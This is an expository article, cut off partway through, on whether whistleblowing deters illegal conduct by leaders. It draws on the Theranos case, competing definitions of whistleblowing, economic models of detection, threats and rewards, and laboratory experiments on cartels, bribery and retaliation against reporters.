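# Whistleblowing as a Deterrent to Illegal Conduct by Leaders

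## What whistleblowing is and how it could deter leaders

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing by an insider to a person or body that may be able to act on it. The whistleblower is usually a current or former employee, and the wrongdoers are often more senior. Leaders of companies and governments can seldom carry out an illegal plan alone. They need others to keep the accounts, run the equipment and deal with customers, and any of those people may learn enough to interest a regulator or prosecutor. A disclosure can expose a crime that has already happened, and the fear of disclosure can deter a leader from committing one, though deterrence is much harder to observe.

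### The Theranos case

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003 and ran it with its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. They told investors that the company's small device could run any standard blood test from a finger prick. According to the US government's appeal brief (United States, 2023), the device only ever handled 12 types of test. Theranos ran most patient samples on other manufacturers' machines and hid this.

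Many of the staff knew, and several scientists who thought the devices too unreliable for patients resigned before Theranos began testing in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, joined the laboratory a month later. According to *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, Fox Business' account of her testimony, she warned colleagues in November 2013 that a device was failing its quality checks. An employee left out some of the data so that the device appeared to pass, and the laboratory ran a patient's sample on it. Cheung took her concerns to Balwani, who asked what qualified her to raise them and whether she wanted to work there. She and a colleague, Tyler Shultz, also spoke to Shultz's grandfather, who sat on the board and dismissed their concerns. These were all internal reports, meaning disclosures made inside the organisation, for example to a manager, a hotline or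 the board.

Cheung resigned in April 2014. The following year she talked to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. This was a public disclosure, meaning one made to the press or directly to the public, with or without legal permission. She also went to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories. That was an external report, meaning a disclosure to a regulator, prosecutor, inspector, legislature or court. Theranos's lawyers sent her a threatening letter, a form of retaliation, which is harm done to someone because they reported.

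The agency inspected the laboratory without notice in late 2015 and found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. Theranos voided every result from its own device and closed its laboratories. A jury later convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients, although Cheung had complained about patient testing. A federal appeal court upheld the convictions in 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, *USA v. Holmes*) and left that result standing in December of that year (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*).

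Whistleblowing helped end the fraud, but the prospect of it did not prevent the fraud. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding three investors, who all bought their shares in 2014, after the scientists had resigned and after Cheung's first warning. Holmes had heard the complaints herself but continued to sell shares.

### Two definitions

Most research on whistleblowing starts from a definition by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. Their *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) defines it as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or organisations that may be able to act on them. Jubb's *Whistleblowing* (1999) argued for a narrower definition, built on the conflict between loyalty to an organisation and loyalty to something else. Jubb defines whistleblowing as "a deliberate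 non-obligatory act of disclosure" (quoted in Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, *Whistleblowing and the machine*, 2026) by a person with privileged access to an organisation's information. The disclosure must go on the public record and be made to an outside body that could correct the wrongdoing.

Definitions of whistleblowing differ most clearly on whether internal reports count. Jubb excludes them, while Near and Miceli include them, partly because nobody had yet shown that complaining inside and outside an organisation were different processes, and partly because the organisation learns from a complaint to anyone that somebody has noticed the practice and wants it stopped. Cheung therefore became a whistleblower in 2013 under Near and Miceli's definition, but only in 2015 under Jubb's.

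Near and Miceli also disagree with Jubb about whether people whose job requires them to report can be whistleblowers. Near and Miceli include them, and give the example of a Defense Department auditor who said the department had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's overpricing. Jubb's definition excludes them because it requires the act to be a free choice. Adam Rosendorff, the Theranos laboratory director, took his worries about patient testing to Holmes and Balwani. Jubb's definition excludes him both because he was responsible for the accuracy of the tests and because he reported his worries inside the company.

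Neither definition requires the act to be illegal. Jubb's covers non-trivial illegality "or other wrongdoing", whether it has happened, is suspected or is still to come. Near and Miceli draw on the sociologist Max Weber in using "illegitimate" for acts that members and society do not accept as within the organisation's authority. For example, some firms once required employees to buy company products, and employees came to reject the rule. A proposal to change a practice that everyone accepts as legitimate is not whistleblowing, however strongly the employee dislikes it.

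The wider definition is more useful for understanding deterrence. A leader who learns of an internal complaint knows there may be a witness, and an employee whom managers ignore may then report outside the organization, as Cheung did. Illegal acts are still the clearest test, because the law attaches a penalty that a leader can weigh in advance. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the definition may need amending if the whistleblower is not human.

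### Neighbouring acts

Some people pass on inside information to gain an advantage, as when an official gives a newspaper a rival's plans to win a budget fight. This differs from whistleblowing because the information need not reveal any wrongdoing, and the recipient need not be able to correct it. Motive is a poor test, and Jubb leaves it out of his definition. An employee who reports a real fraud out of spite or for a reward is still a whistleblower.

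Civil disobedience is closer to whistleblowing, and Near and Miceli call the two "somewhat analogous". Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish them by purpose. Someone who commits civil disobedience openly breaks a law they think seriously harmful, accepts the punishment, and hopes to change the law. A whistleblower wants to prompt an investigation, may stay anonymous, and usually does not object to confidentiality as a general rule. The distinction is less clear for state secrets. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, treats the unauthorised disclosure of classified information as "political vigilantism" but argues that it can be justified on grounds similar to those for civil disobedience.

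Refusing to take part is another response. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", or leaving, from "voice", or speaking up. The scientists who resigned before the Walgreens launch chose exit. Refusal can stop a crime when the person refusing is hard to replace, but it gives outsiders no information, and leaders can often find someone more willing to go along. After Rosendorff resigned in November 2014, Theranos hired Balwani's dermatologist as laboratory director. The dermatologist visited the laboratory twice and, according to the United States, worked a total of about ten hours that year.

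Auditors carry out routine checks on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, and they see what the organisation gives them. A whistleblower starts with knowledge of a particular wrong. The two work well together because auditors can use a tip to decide where to look.

### From disclosure to deterrence

Whistleblowing can deter a leader only if several conditions hold. Someone must know of the wrongdoing and be willing to report it. The report must reach a recipient who has power over the leader and who believes it, or at least checks it. A sanction must follow. The leader must also foresee all this when deciding whether to break the law.

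Each step can fail. Leaders can split up the work so that no subordinate sees enough of it to recognise a crime. People who do recognise one may keep quiet. Near and Miceli suggest that observers speak up only if they think the wrongdoing is serious, know where to report it, expect the report to do some good and can bear the personal consequences. They cite a 1981 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of some 12,000 randomly chosen federal employees, 65% of whom responded. About 80% of respondents named the likelihood that a report would be effective as one of their two most important considerations, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. If that ordering holds generally, a law that protects whistleblowers will achieve little in places where staff expect nobody to act on their reports.

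The early reports at Theranos failed at the third step. They went to Holmes, to Balwani and to a director who trusted them, so for more than a year nobody with both the power and the will to stop Holmes had the information. The next obstacle was being believed. Cheung was junior, and Holmes's lawyers emphasized this at trial. The inspection settled whether the reports were accurate, and Holmes conceded in court that the agency's report vindicated what Cheung and Shultz had told the company in early 2014.

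Holmes's trial came nearly eight years after Cheung's first warning, and her time in prison may yet be cut short. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) describes her request for early release with almost six years still to serve. *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) gives August 2027 as the date of that move. Customers and investors can also punish leaders by leaving within days of a news story, and leaders may fear that more than a court's sanctions.

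The threat of punishment, however real, deters leaders only if they take it seriously, and there is some evidence that Holmes and Balwani did not at Theranos. Around the time of the inspections, they boasted in private that they could "run circles around others and fda" (the Food and Drug Administration). A leader who overestimates the danger, by contrast, may stay within the law even if no subordinate would ever have spoken up.

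Each step depends on the ones before it, so their chances multiply. If, for illustration, each of the first five steps has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the wrongdoing ends in a sanction about 17% of the time. Making every witness willing to report raises the figure only to 24%. If no recipient has power over the leader, the figure is zero, however willing staff are to report. The largest proportional gains come from fixing the weakest step, which will differ between organisations.

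### Expected punishment

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard account of why these chances should matter to an offender. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed crime as a choice that responds to the probability of discovery and conviction and to the size and form of the punishment. In the simplest version, a person who is indifferent to risk offends when

*g* > *p* × *f*,

where *g* is the gain from the offence, *p* the probability of punishment and *f* the loss if punished. Take a leader who would gain $10 million and would lose $40 million if punished. At a probability of 17% the expected loss is $6.8 million, and the crime pays. At 24% the expected loss is $9.6 million and the crime still pays, just. Above 25% it does not.

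Whistleblowing mainly affects the detection probability, *p*, which is the wrongdoer's estimate of the chance that someone able to punish the act will learn of it. Formal models build on this by letting leaders anticipate their subordinates' choices and pay for silence.

The account fits some leaders better than others. Holmes's lawyer told the jury that she was guilty of little more than naivety, and a founder who sincerely expects the product to work next month may not think she is risking punishment. A given chance of detection also deters desperate leaders less, because when honesty would ruin them too, getting caught later adds a smaller loss. In November 2013, Theranos had about $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, so without new money it had perhaps two months left.

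### Specific and general deterrence

Specific deterrence here means a fall in the kind of wrongdoing that a report exposed. For example, after a nurse reports false billing for one treatment, hospitals might stop billing falsely for that treatment. General deterrence is a fall in other wrongdoing, by people who were not exposed but fear they could be. A hospital might stop a different fraud, for instance, because its managers worry that their own nurses will report it.

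Stopping an offender is different from deterrence. Closing Theranos's laboratories ended its unreliable tests, whether or not it made anyone more afraid of punishment. General deterrence would mean that founders of other companies now make fewer false claims, which a single case cannot show. Most of the possible benefit comes from general deterrence, because far more leaders might hold back than are ever reported.

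### The measurement problem

The deterrent effect of whistleblowing is hard to measure because researchers see only the wrongdoing that somebody detects. The number of known cases is the number of offences multiplied by the share detected, and a new law may change both. For example, if 20% of 100 frauds a year are detected, and a reform doubles that share to 40% while deterring a fifth of the frauds, known cases rise from 20 to 32. The reform looks like a failure, although fraud has fallen from 100 cases to 80. A drop in reports is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that leaders are behaving honestly or that staff are afraid to report them.

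A well-known count of who uncovers fraud has the same limit. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 in companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, 6%. Because the count includes only frauds that came out, it can't measure how many stayed hidden, or how many executives thought about fraud and decided against it. Researchers also have to decide whom to credit for each discovery. For example, a newspaper broke the Theranos story, but former employees had talked to the reporter.

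The different kinds of evidence get round the problem to different degrees. Economic models avoid it by assuming that leaders and staff respond to incentives in a certain way. They can show what would follow from that assumption, but not whether it is true. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sees every offence, reported or not, and can assign protections and rewards at random, but participants risk a few dollars rather than their careers. Natural experiments compare those affected by an outside event, such as a new law, with those who were not. They come closest to measuring general deterrence among real leaders, provided the researcher has some sign of wrongdoing that does not depend on reports, such as irregular accounts or tax payments. Those signs are indirect and may change for other reasons.

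Surveys and case files on people who reported are good evidence about willingness to report and retaliation, but almost none about crimes that leaders were deterred from committing. The records of legal programmes count tips, penalties and payments, so they can show that reports lead to sanctions, but not that leaders expected them to. Government cases are few, and most are known because they became scandals, but they are still the best evidence of what happens when a suspected leader also has authority over the body that receives the report.

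## Economic models of the threat of disclosure

A leader who needs many people to carry out a crime also creates many possible informants. Suppose that *n* people know about the crime and that each reports it with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep quiet is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the detection probability is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of detection is 64% when 20 people know and 14% when three know. The leader in the earlier example, with $10 million to gain and $40 million to lose, offends only if the chance of punishment is below 25%. If every report leads to punishment, it takes at least six informed people to deter this leader, because the chance of detection is 23% with five people and 26% with six.

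Even timid staff can restrain a leader if there are enough of them, because the chance that at least one will report illegal conduct rises with their number. This reasoning assumes that people decide independently and that a single report is enough, and both assumptions often fail.

### How witnesses influence one another

People may wait for somebody else to report. Suppose each witness would gain twice as much from stopping the crime as they would lose by reporting it. A lone witness would report. When several people know, each would prefer that someone else report, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour, each witness is indifferent between reporting and waiting. That happens when the chance that all the others stay silent equals the ratio of the loss to the gain, which here is one half. Each witness then reports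 29% of the time if there are three witnesses, and less than 4% of the time if there are 20. The detection probability falls from 65% to 52%, so telling more people makes the leader slightly safer, though either probability would still deter the leader in the example.

Detection is less likely when employees share the same fears. Suppose each of 20 employees has a 5% chance of reporting. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports is 64%. But if they have all heard the same story about what happened to the last informant, they will tend to speak up or keep quiet together. In the extreme case, either all of them report or none do, and the detection probability is only 5%, as it might be with 20 identical copies of an AI system. In a milder case, there is an even chance that the whole staff thinks reporting is hopeless, and otherwise each person independently reports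 with probability 10%. The average is still 5% per person, but the detection probability is 44%.

A leader can also choose people for their loyalty. If each has a 1% chance of reporting, the leader can tell up to 28 of them and keep the chance of any report below the 25% threshold. But the most loyal candidate is seldom the most able, so the leader usually gives up some competence. Theranos may have made this tradeoff when it chose Balwani's dermatologist to direct its laboratory.

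Some witnesses are accomplices, or at least have something to hide. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this problem in the hospitals of Britain's National Health Service. A member of staff reports a violation to management, and colleagues then decide whether to back the report. Management cannot see how serious the violation is, and acts only if a large enough share of colleagues support the reporter. Each colleague does so only if the violation seems more serious than a cutoff,

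*θ\** = (1/*B*) × [*k* + *φH* + *Δ* × *s\**/(1 − *s\**)].

Here *B* is the credit, per unit of seriousness, for supporting a report that management upholds, and *k* is the trouble of giving evidence. *φH* is the harm a colleague expects if investigators look into their own conduct. *Δ* is how much worse off a supporter is than a silent colleague if management rejects the report, and *s\** is the share of support that management requires. For example, if *B* and *k* are 1, *φH* is 4, *Δ* is 2 and *s\** is one half, colleagues support reports only of violations with a seriousness above 7. If they did not fear self-incrimination (*φH* = 0), the cutoff would be 3.

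This formula leaves out the harm that the reporter suffers, so in Ercole's model a law that protects reporters would produce more reports without making colleagues more willing to back them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, adapted from the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of price-fixing cartels who confess. The law professors Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, doubt that leniency works as well against fraud, partly because the informant may have done nothing wrong. That objection is weaker in Ercole's setting, where many witnesses took part in the practice they would describe. A bigger difficulty in applying the model to criminal leaders is that management receives the report. When management is the offender, support from colleagues matters only if it reaches someone else.

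### How leaders can respond

The simplest response to the threat of disclosure is to tell fewer people. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by the accounting researchers Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng, in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager tells the worker when the regulator offers moderate rewards but withholds the information when the rewards are very large, so fewer reports reach the regulator and the defect may go unrepaired. Zheng cites Elizabeth Holmes's tight control of information at Theranos as an example of the harm such secrecy can do.

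However, the model concerns a defect that the manager finds, not a crime that the manager plans. Secrecy about a planned crime may partly benefit society, because a leader who dares to tell only five people cannot commit a fraud that needs at least six accomplices.

Leaders can also share the proceeds of a crime with insiders to keep them quiet. Suppose a crime yields $10 million and each insider would net $1 million by reporting it and collecting a reward. The leader must then offer each of them at least $1 million. Silencing three people costs $3 million and leaves the leader $7 million, but silencing 20 costs twice what the crime yields. Rewards therefore work best against crimes that need many people. An insider might also take the money and report anyway, since no court will enforce the bargain. But anyone who accepts a share becomes an accomplice, which gives them more reason to stay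 silent.

If leaders avoid written records, as many people may still know about the crime, but they can prove less. If investigations find enough evidence only 30% of the time, the chance of punishment with 20 informed people falls from 64% to 19%, and committing the crime is again in the leader's interest. Without documents, prosecutors may want several witnesses. The chance that at least two of the 20 come forward independently is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 8%.

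Leaders may use several of these methods at once. Ercole cites the case of the Countess of Chester Hospital, whose chief executive had made legally protected disclosures about the board's conduct. In 2025, an employment tribunal found that the chairman and three directors had conspired to remove the chief executive. They offered a settlement if the chief executive withdrew the disclosures, and they deleted messages.

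### Threats, and reports that nobody can verify

Threatening someone often takes fewer resources than bribing them, because a leader whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game between an authority, a possible offender and a subordinate who can report the offender but can't prove the claim. The offender doesn't see the report but sees whether the authority intervenes, and can retaliate against the subordinate if it does.

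Suppose the authority investigates every report and never investigates otherwise. If there is an investigation, the leader knows that the subordinate reported the crime. If the subordinate would gain 10 units from reporting a crime that investigators then find, perhaps as a reward or a clear conscience, the leader need only threaten a harm slightly greater than 10 units. The subordinate then keeps quiet, so there is no investigation and the leader never has to carry out the threat.

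Now suppose the authority investigates half of all reports, and investigates a quarter of the time when it receives no report. A subordinate who reports has a 50% chance of gaining 10 and suffering the retaliation. One who keeps quiet still has a 25% chance of suffering it, because the leader cannot tell whether a report prompted the investigation. Reporting raises the expected gain by 5 but raises the expected retaliation by only a quarter of the threatened harm, so the leader must now threaten harm greater than 20 to deter reporting. The table shows how the required threat grows as the two investigation rates get closer.

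| Chance of investigation after a report | Chance without a report | Harm the leader must threaten | Chance of having to punish a silent subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | More than 10 | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | More than 20 | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | More than 50 | 40% |

This is why Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority's response to informants must be partly unpredictable, so that an investigation doesn't give the informant away. The leader then has to carry out threats against people who stayed loyal, which is expensive and gives staff less reason to be loyal. The drawback is that the authority ignores some true reports and investigates some honest firms. If it ignored all reports, informants would be completely safe but their information would be useless.

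The example also depends on the subordinate gaining something from reporting. If the subordinate cares only that investigators find the crime, whether or not a report prompted them, a threat just above 10 is enough in every row. Random investigations still force the leader to punish silent staff, but they no longer make intimidation harder. This is a reason to combine them with a reward for reporting or a penalty for concealing the crime.

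Reports can be rare even where crime is common, and intimidation is one reason. If random investigations stop the threats from working, reports may rise even as crime falls. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still use unverifiable reports to judge a policy if it accounts for how the policy changes people's willingness to report. In the example, doubling both investigation rates, from 25% and 20% to 50% and 40%, leaves the required threat at 50. Staff who face a given threat are therefore as willing to report as before, so a fall in reports after such a change would be much better evidence that leaders are committing fewer crimes.

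A single unverifiable report is weak evidence, but requiring several before convicting a leader can weaken deterrence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a leader who has two opportunities to offend, each in front of a different witness. A judge convicts if the leader is sufficiently likely to have committed at least one offence. When the punishment is severe, the judge ends up convicting only if both witnesses accuse the leader, and the leader responds by committing at most one offence. A witness who sees an offence can then infer that the other witness probably saw nothing and so may not accuse the leader. Because a lone accuser faces a greater risk of retaliation, witnesses become more reluctant to report, their reports become less informative, and leaders offend more often. With more witnesses, the reports become less informative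 even when the judge considers them all together.

Pei and Strulovici find that the problem disappears if the judge considers each accusation separately. A milder punishment can also deter more offences, because the judge may then convict on a single accusation. This conflicts with Becker's observation that very severe punishments reduce the cost of enforcement. The result fits offences such as extortion or sexual assault, where each victim sees a different act. It applies less well to a fraud in which 20 accountants see the same false ledger, since each knows that the others saw it too.

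### How large a reward should be

Becker and George Stigler suggested in 1974 that private enforcers could keep the fines they won from offenders. An enforcer who would receive the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Unlike professional enforcers, whistleblowers usually come across the crime by accident and may lose their careers by reporting it.

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) adds to the theory the whistleblower's personal losses from reporting and the risk that rewards encourage false reports. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) examines the smallest reward that would still deter the crime. This reward must be larger when the offender's gain is large relative to the sanction, when the whistleblower loses more by reporting, and when true reports are more likely to fail.

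Suppose one employee knows of a leader's crime, and the personal cost of reporting it is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $4 million. The employee reports if the reward, multiplied by the chance that the report succeeds, exceeds that cost. If the sanction is four times the leader's gain, a 25% chance of punishment is enough to deter the crime. This requires a reward of about $1.6 million if true reports succeed 80% of the time, but $4 million if they succeed only half the time. The reward rises this steeply because a lower success rate makes the employee less willing to report and each report less likely to lead to punishment. If the sanction is only twice the gain, deterrence requires a 50% chance of punishment, and the reward at an 80% success rate rises to about $3.1 million. As Givati points out, a minor offence may therefore need a larger reward than a serious one if the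 law punishes it lightly.

The reward can also affect reporting inside the firm. In Iwasaki's model, internal reporting rises at first as the external reward grows, then falls to zero. The initial rise may occur because managers who fear an external report listen more carefully to internal ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) describes a trade-off in which a larger reward makes the crime less likely, but a very large one discourages the internal reports that could limit its harm. Losing those reports matters little if the leader is the criminal, because they would probably have gone to the wrong person.

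### Screening out weak claims

Casey and Niblett worry more about the quality of reports than about their number. They imagine 1,000 firms with government contracts worth $20 million each. One hundred of the firms could each gain $6 million by lying about their materials, and each would owe $20 million in damages if caught. These firms will cheat unless the chance of punishment exceeds 30%. The agency can conduct 50 investigations, so if it picks firms at random, the chance of punishment is 5% and all 100 cheat.

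Employees could tell the agency where to look. Some have strong evidence, such as an incriminating document, and are certain to win. Others have heard rumours, which are right 10% of the time. If only employees with strong evidence report, and half of the cheating firms have such an employee, a cheat faces a 50% chance of investigation and fraud does not pay. But suppose the agency receives 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones, and cannot tell them apart. Its 50 investigations then catch ten cheats, or 10% of them, and fraud pays again. (Casey and Niblett give the cheat's risk as 20%, but that is the share of investigations that find fraud. Either figure is too low to deter.)

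The size of the reward determines who reports. If reporting costs an employee *c*, the chance of winning is *p* and the damages are *D*, the employee reports when the reward, as a share of damages, exceeds *c*/(*pD*). If the cost is $250,000, an employee with strong evidence needs more than 1.25% of the damages and one with a rumour needs more than 12.5%. At a 10% reward, only employees with strong evidence report. At 25%, employees with rumours report too and their reports overwhelm the agency, so a larger reward can lead to more fraud. Guaranteeing anonymity so that reporting costs nothing has the same effect, because any chance of a reward is then worth taking.

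As a remedy, Casey and Niblett propose a cost that falls only on whistleblowers who lose. They find such a cost in the qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The US False Claims Act allows these suits over fraud against the government. The whistleblower has to pay lawyers, persuade a judge that the claim meets the legal requirements, and try to persuade the Department of Justice to join the case. By contrast, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets people report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission at little cost. If losing a suit costs an extra $500,000, an employee with a rumour needs a 35% share for suing to be worthwhile, while an employee with certain proof still needs only 1.25%, so a 25% reward attracts only the employee with proof.

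The history of qui tam suits gives this idea some support. Casey and Niblett report that plaintiffs win about 95% of the cases that the Department of Justice joins and about 5% of the others. The department may be good at recognising strong cases, although its help probably also explains some of the wins.

The case for screening depends on how hard it is to tell good tips from bad ones. Casey and Niblett accept that some tips are laughable and others obviously sound, and their argument concerns the many in between. Their example is Harry Markopolos, who warned the Securities and Exchange Commission over nine years that Bernard Madoff's investment results were mathematically impossible. But the commission missed his warnings before the Dodd-Frank rewards existed, so a flood of reward seekers cannot have been the cause.

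Screening gives leaders another reason to avoid records. An employee who truthfully reports a spoken order may have only a 10% chance of proving it, and a costly lawsuit discourages that employee just as it discourages one who is repeating gossip. For crimes that leave few documents, a cheap and confidential tip may be better because an agency can combine several people's accounts.

### False accusation and blackmail

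False reports weaken deterrence even when they lead to more punishment. A leader compares the risk of punishment for breaking the law with the risk of punishment while obeying it, and deterrence depends on the difference. If an innocent leader has a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, the guilty leader in the running example must face a chance of more than 35% to be deterred. Givati concludes that the reward should be higher when false reports are more likely to succeed, because a higher reward increases true reports more than false ones. Casey and Niblett would expect the opposite if the extra reports used up the investigators' time.

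Another approach is to punish people who lie. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model rewards together with penalties for false reports and the accuracy of courts. Severe retaliation requires larger rewards, which require tougher penalties for lying. Spagnolo and colleagues conclude that such programmes are unworkable where legal institutions are weak, because courts that make many mistakes may penalise honest informants and reward liars. Leaders in these places may also have the most reason to fear honest courts and the most power to prevent them.

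An insider can also demand money for keeping quiet. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows their own productivity, while the supervisor has only a rough idea of it. A highly productive worker earns more if the supervisor describes them as unproductive, and so may offer a bribe. Only a highly productive worker would make that offer, so it reveals their productivity. The owner can therefore promise to compensate a supervisor who breaks the deal and reports it. The worker foresees this and never offers the bribe, so the owner never has to pay.

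That promise lets the supervisor blackmail a worker by threatening to report a deal that never took place. The less productive worker, who had no reason to offer a bribe, would pay more to avoid the false report than the productive one would. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose letting the worker report the blackmail, which slightly reduces the supervisor's pay. The supervisor then loses by making the threat, and both the bribery and the blackmail disappear.

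This solution costs the owner nothing only because the bribe reveals something the supervisor didn't already know for certain. But an accountant who has already seen the false ledger learns nothing new about the fraud when the chief executive offers money, so the owner would have to pay rewards to prevent that bargain. Blackmail of a guilty leader keeps the crime hidden, but a leader who expects accomplices to keep demanding money may decide that the crime isn't worth committing.

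### Which predictions researchers can test

Authorities already collect data on some of the outcomes these models predict. Casey and Niblett's model predicts that larger rewards will lower the share of tips that lead to penalties, and that imposing costs on whistleblowers who lose their cases will raise it. Ercole's model predicts that protecting reporters will produce more reports without raising the share that investigators uphold, whereas an amnesty for witnesses will raise that share. Testing either model against these data would not be conclusive, because the mix of real offences might change at the same time.

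Researchers can test whether the fear of disclosure reduces wrongdoing by using data that don't depend on reports, such as the Medicare billing records that the economist Jetson Leder-Luis used. The *n*-person formula implies that the effect should usually be larger for a fraud that needs a whole billing department than for one an executive can commit alone. If it is no larger, shared fear or waiting for others to report may be offsetting the added deterrence from having more potential whistleblowers.

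Leaders' responses are the hardest part to observe because companies do not record whom an executive decided not to tell, and people who are successfully bribed or threatened do not complain. Researchers can observe these choices in a laboratory. They can also vary the rate of random investigations to test Chassang and Padró i Miquel's prediction that such investigations make intimidation less effective.

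## Laboratory experiments on reporting and wrongdoing

Researchers can see every offence in a laboratory experiment, so they can measure effects on reporting and wrongdoing separately. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers usually increase reporting, but their effect on wrongdoing is less consistent. The effect can be strong when accomplices profit by betraying one another, and can disappear when investigators act on fewer of the reports they receive.

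### Accomplices who can report one another

Price-fixing is a convenient crime to study because it needs at least two firms, and each can turn in the other. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 students in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in pairs. In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. A player who charged 7 while the partner charged 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. Before choosing, the two could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, but they did not have to charge the price they settled on.

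One group of players faced no law against cartels. For the others, an unreported cartel had a 10% chance of discovery in each round, and if it was discovered, each member was fined 200 points. These players could also report the cartel, either secretly before seeing the partner's price or openly afterwards. Under "fines only", a member who reported still paid the full fine. Under "leniency", a member who reported alone paid nothing, and under "reward" that member also received the partner's fine.

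| Regime | Chance per round that a member reported an existing cartel | Share of pairs in a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Not possible | 96% | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 9% | 58% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 51% | 26% | 4.8 |
| Reward | 94% | 23% | 4.0 |

Official detection alone was a weak threat, since it cost each member an expected 20 points a round against 80 points of extra profit. Under leniency, the main danger was that a partner could undercut the agreed price and report the cartel in the same round. Players who undercut their partners also secretly reported them 70% of the time under leniency, but almost never when there were only fines.

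When reporting was rewarded, members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round. Even so, players tried to form cartels more often than under leniency (48% of the time against 38%), apparently because some of them wanted a partner to report for the reward. Those cartels did customers little harm, and prices were the lowest of the four regimes, so counting conspiracies can be a misleading way to measure crime. The result should still worry a leader looking for accomplices, because the person who agrees most readily may be after the reward.

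In a 2007 cartel experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, groups of three set prices only once. According to Bigoni and colleagues, leniency reduced cartels there too, but players formed more cartels when reporting earned a reward than under ordinary fines. Players could report only after seeing everyone's prices, and the fine was 10% of revenue, so a player whom the others had undercut had no revenue and paid no fine. Players also had no later rounds in which to learn that their partners would betray them, so rewards may need time to work.

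The fines-only regime reduced the number of cartels, but average prices rose above their level with no law because the remaining cartels were more stable. When only the partner had cheated on the agreed price, players reported the cartel openly 29% of the time, although they lost 200 points too. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. The threat of being reported had been deterring players from cheating on each other. An accomplice who will go to prison along with the leader can make the same threat, and the law weakens it by treating the first person to confess more leniently than the rest.

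Distrust can deter people even without police work. In a later experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, 2014) found that under leniency, a high fine strongly discouraged cartels even when there was no chance of outside detection.

In bribery, too, both parties gain from the deal, here an official and a client. Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, let subjects exchange bribes for favours and varied who could report the exchange for a reward. Bribes and corrupt favours fell sharply when both sides could report, but letting only one side report had no significant deterrent effect. This may be because two potential informants each have to worry about the other reporting first, while a sole informant can wait.

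*Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption* (Wu and Abbink, 2013), an earlier version of the study, also describes rewards as a potent deterrent in one-off dealings but only weakly effective between people who expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each side gains 10 from a corrupt deal and could collect 30 by reporting it. Reporting is better if this is their only deal, but silence is worth more if they expect four or more. A chief executive and a finance director work together every day, so the weaker result is more relevant to them.

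### Protecting employees who report

Most employees who discover a crime are not partners in it, and they have a job to lose. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied this situation with 648 subjects, nearly all students, at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, at the expense of a third party. An employee saw whether the employer broke the rule and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. If the prosecutor investigated and found a violation, the employer paid a fine of 60 points. The employer knew whether the employee had reported and could then dismiss them, in which case the employee lost a wage of 40 points. In the main comparison, half the employees were more productive than a replacement and half were less productive, so the employer had a reason to dismiss the less productive ones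 whether or not they reported.

Employers retaliated against employees who reported, even though dismissing a productive employee lost them 10 points of output. When whistleblowers had no legal protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported and only 1% of those who did not.

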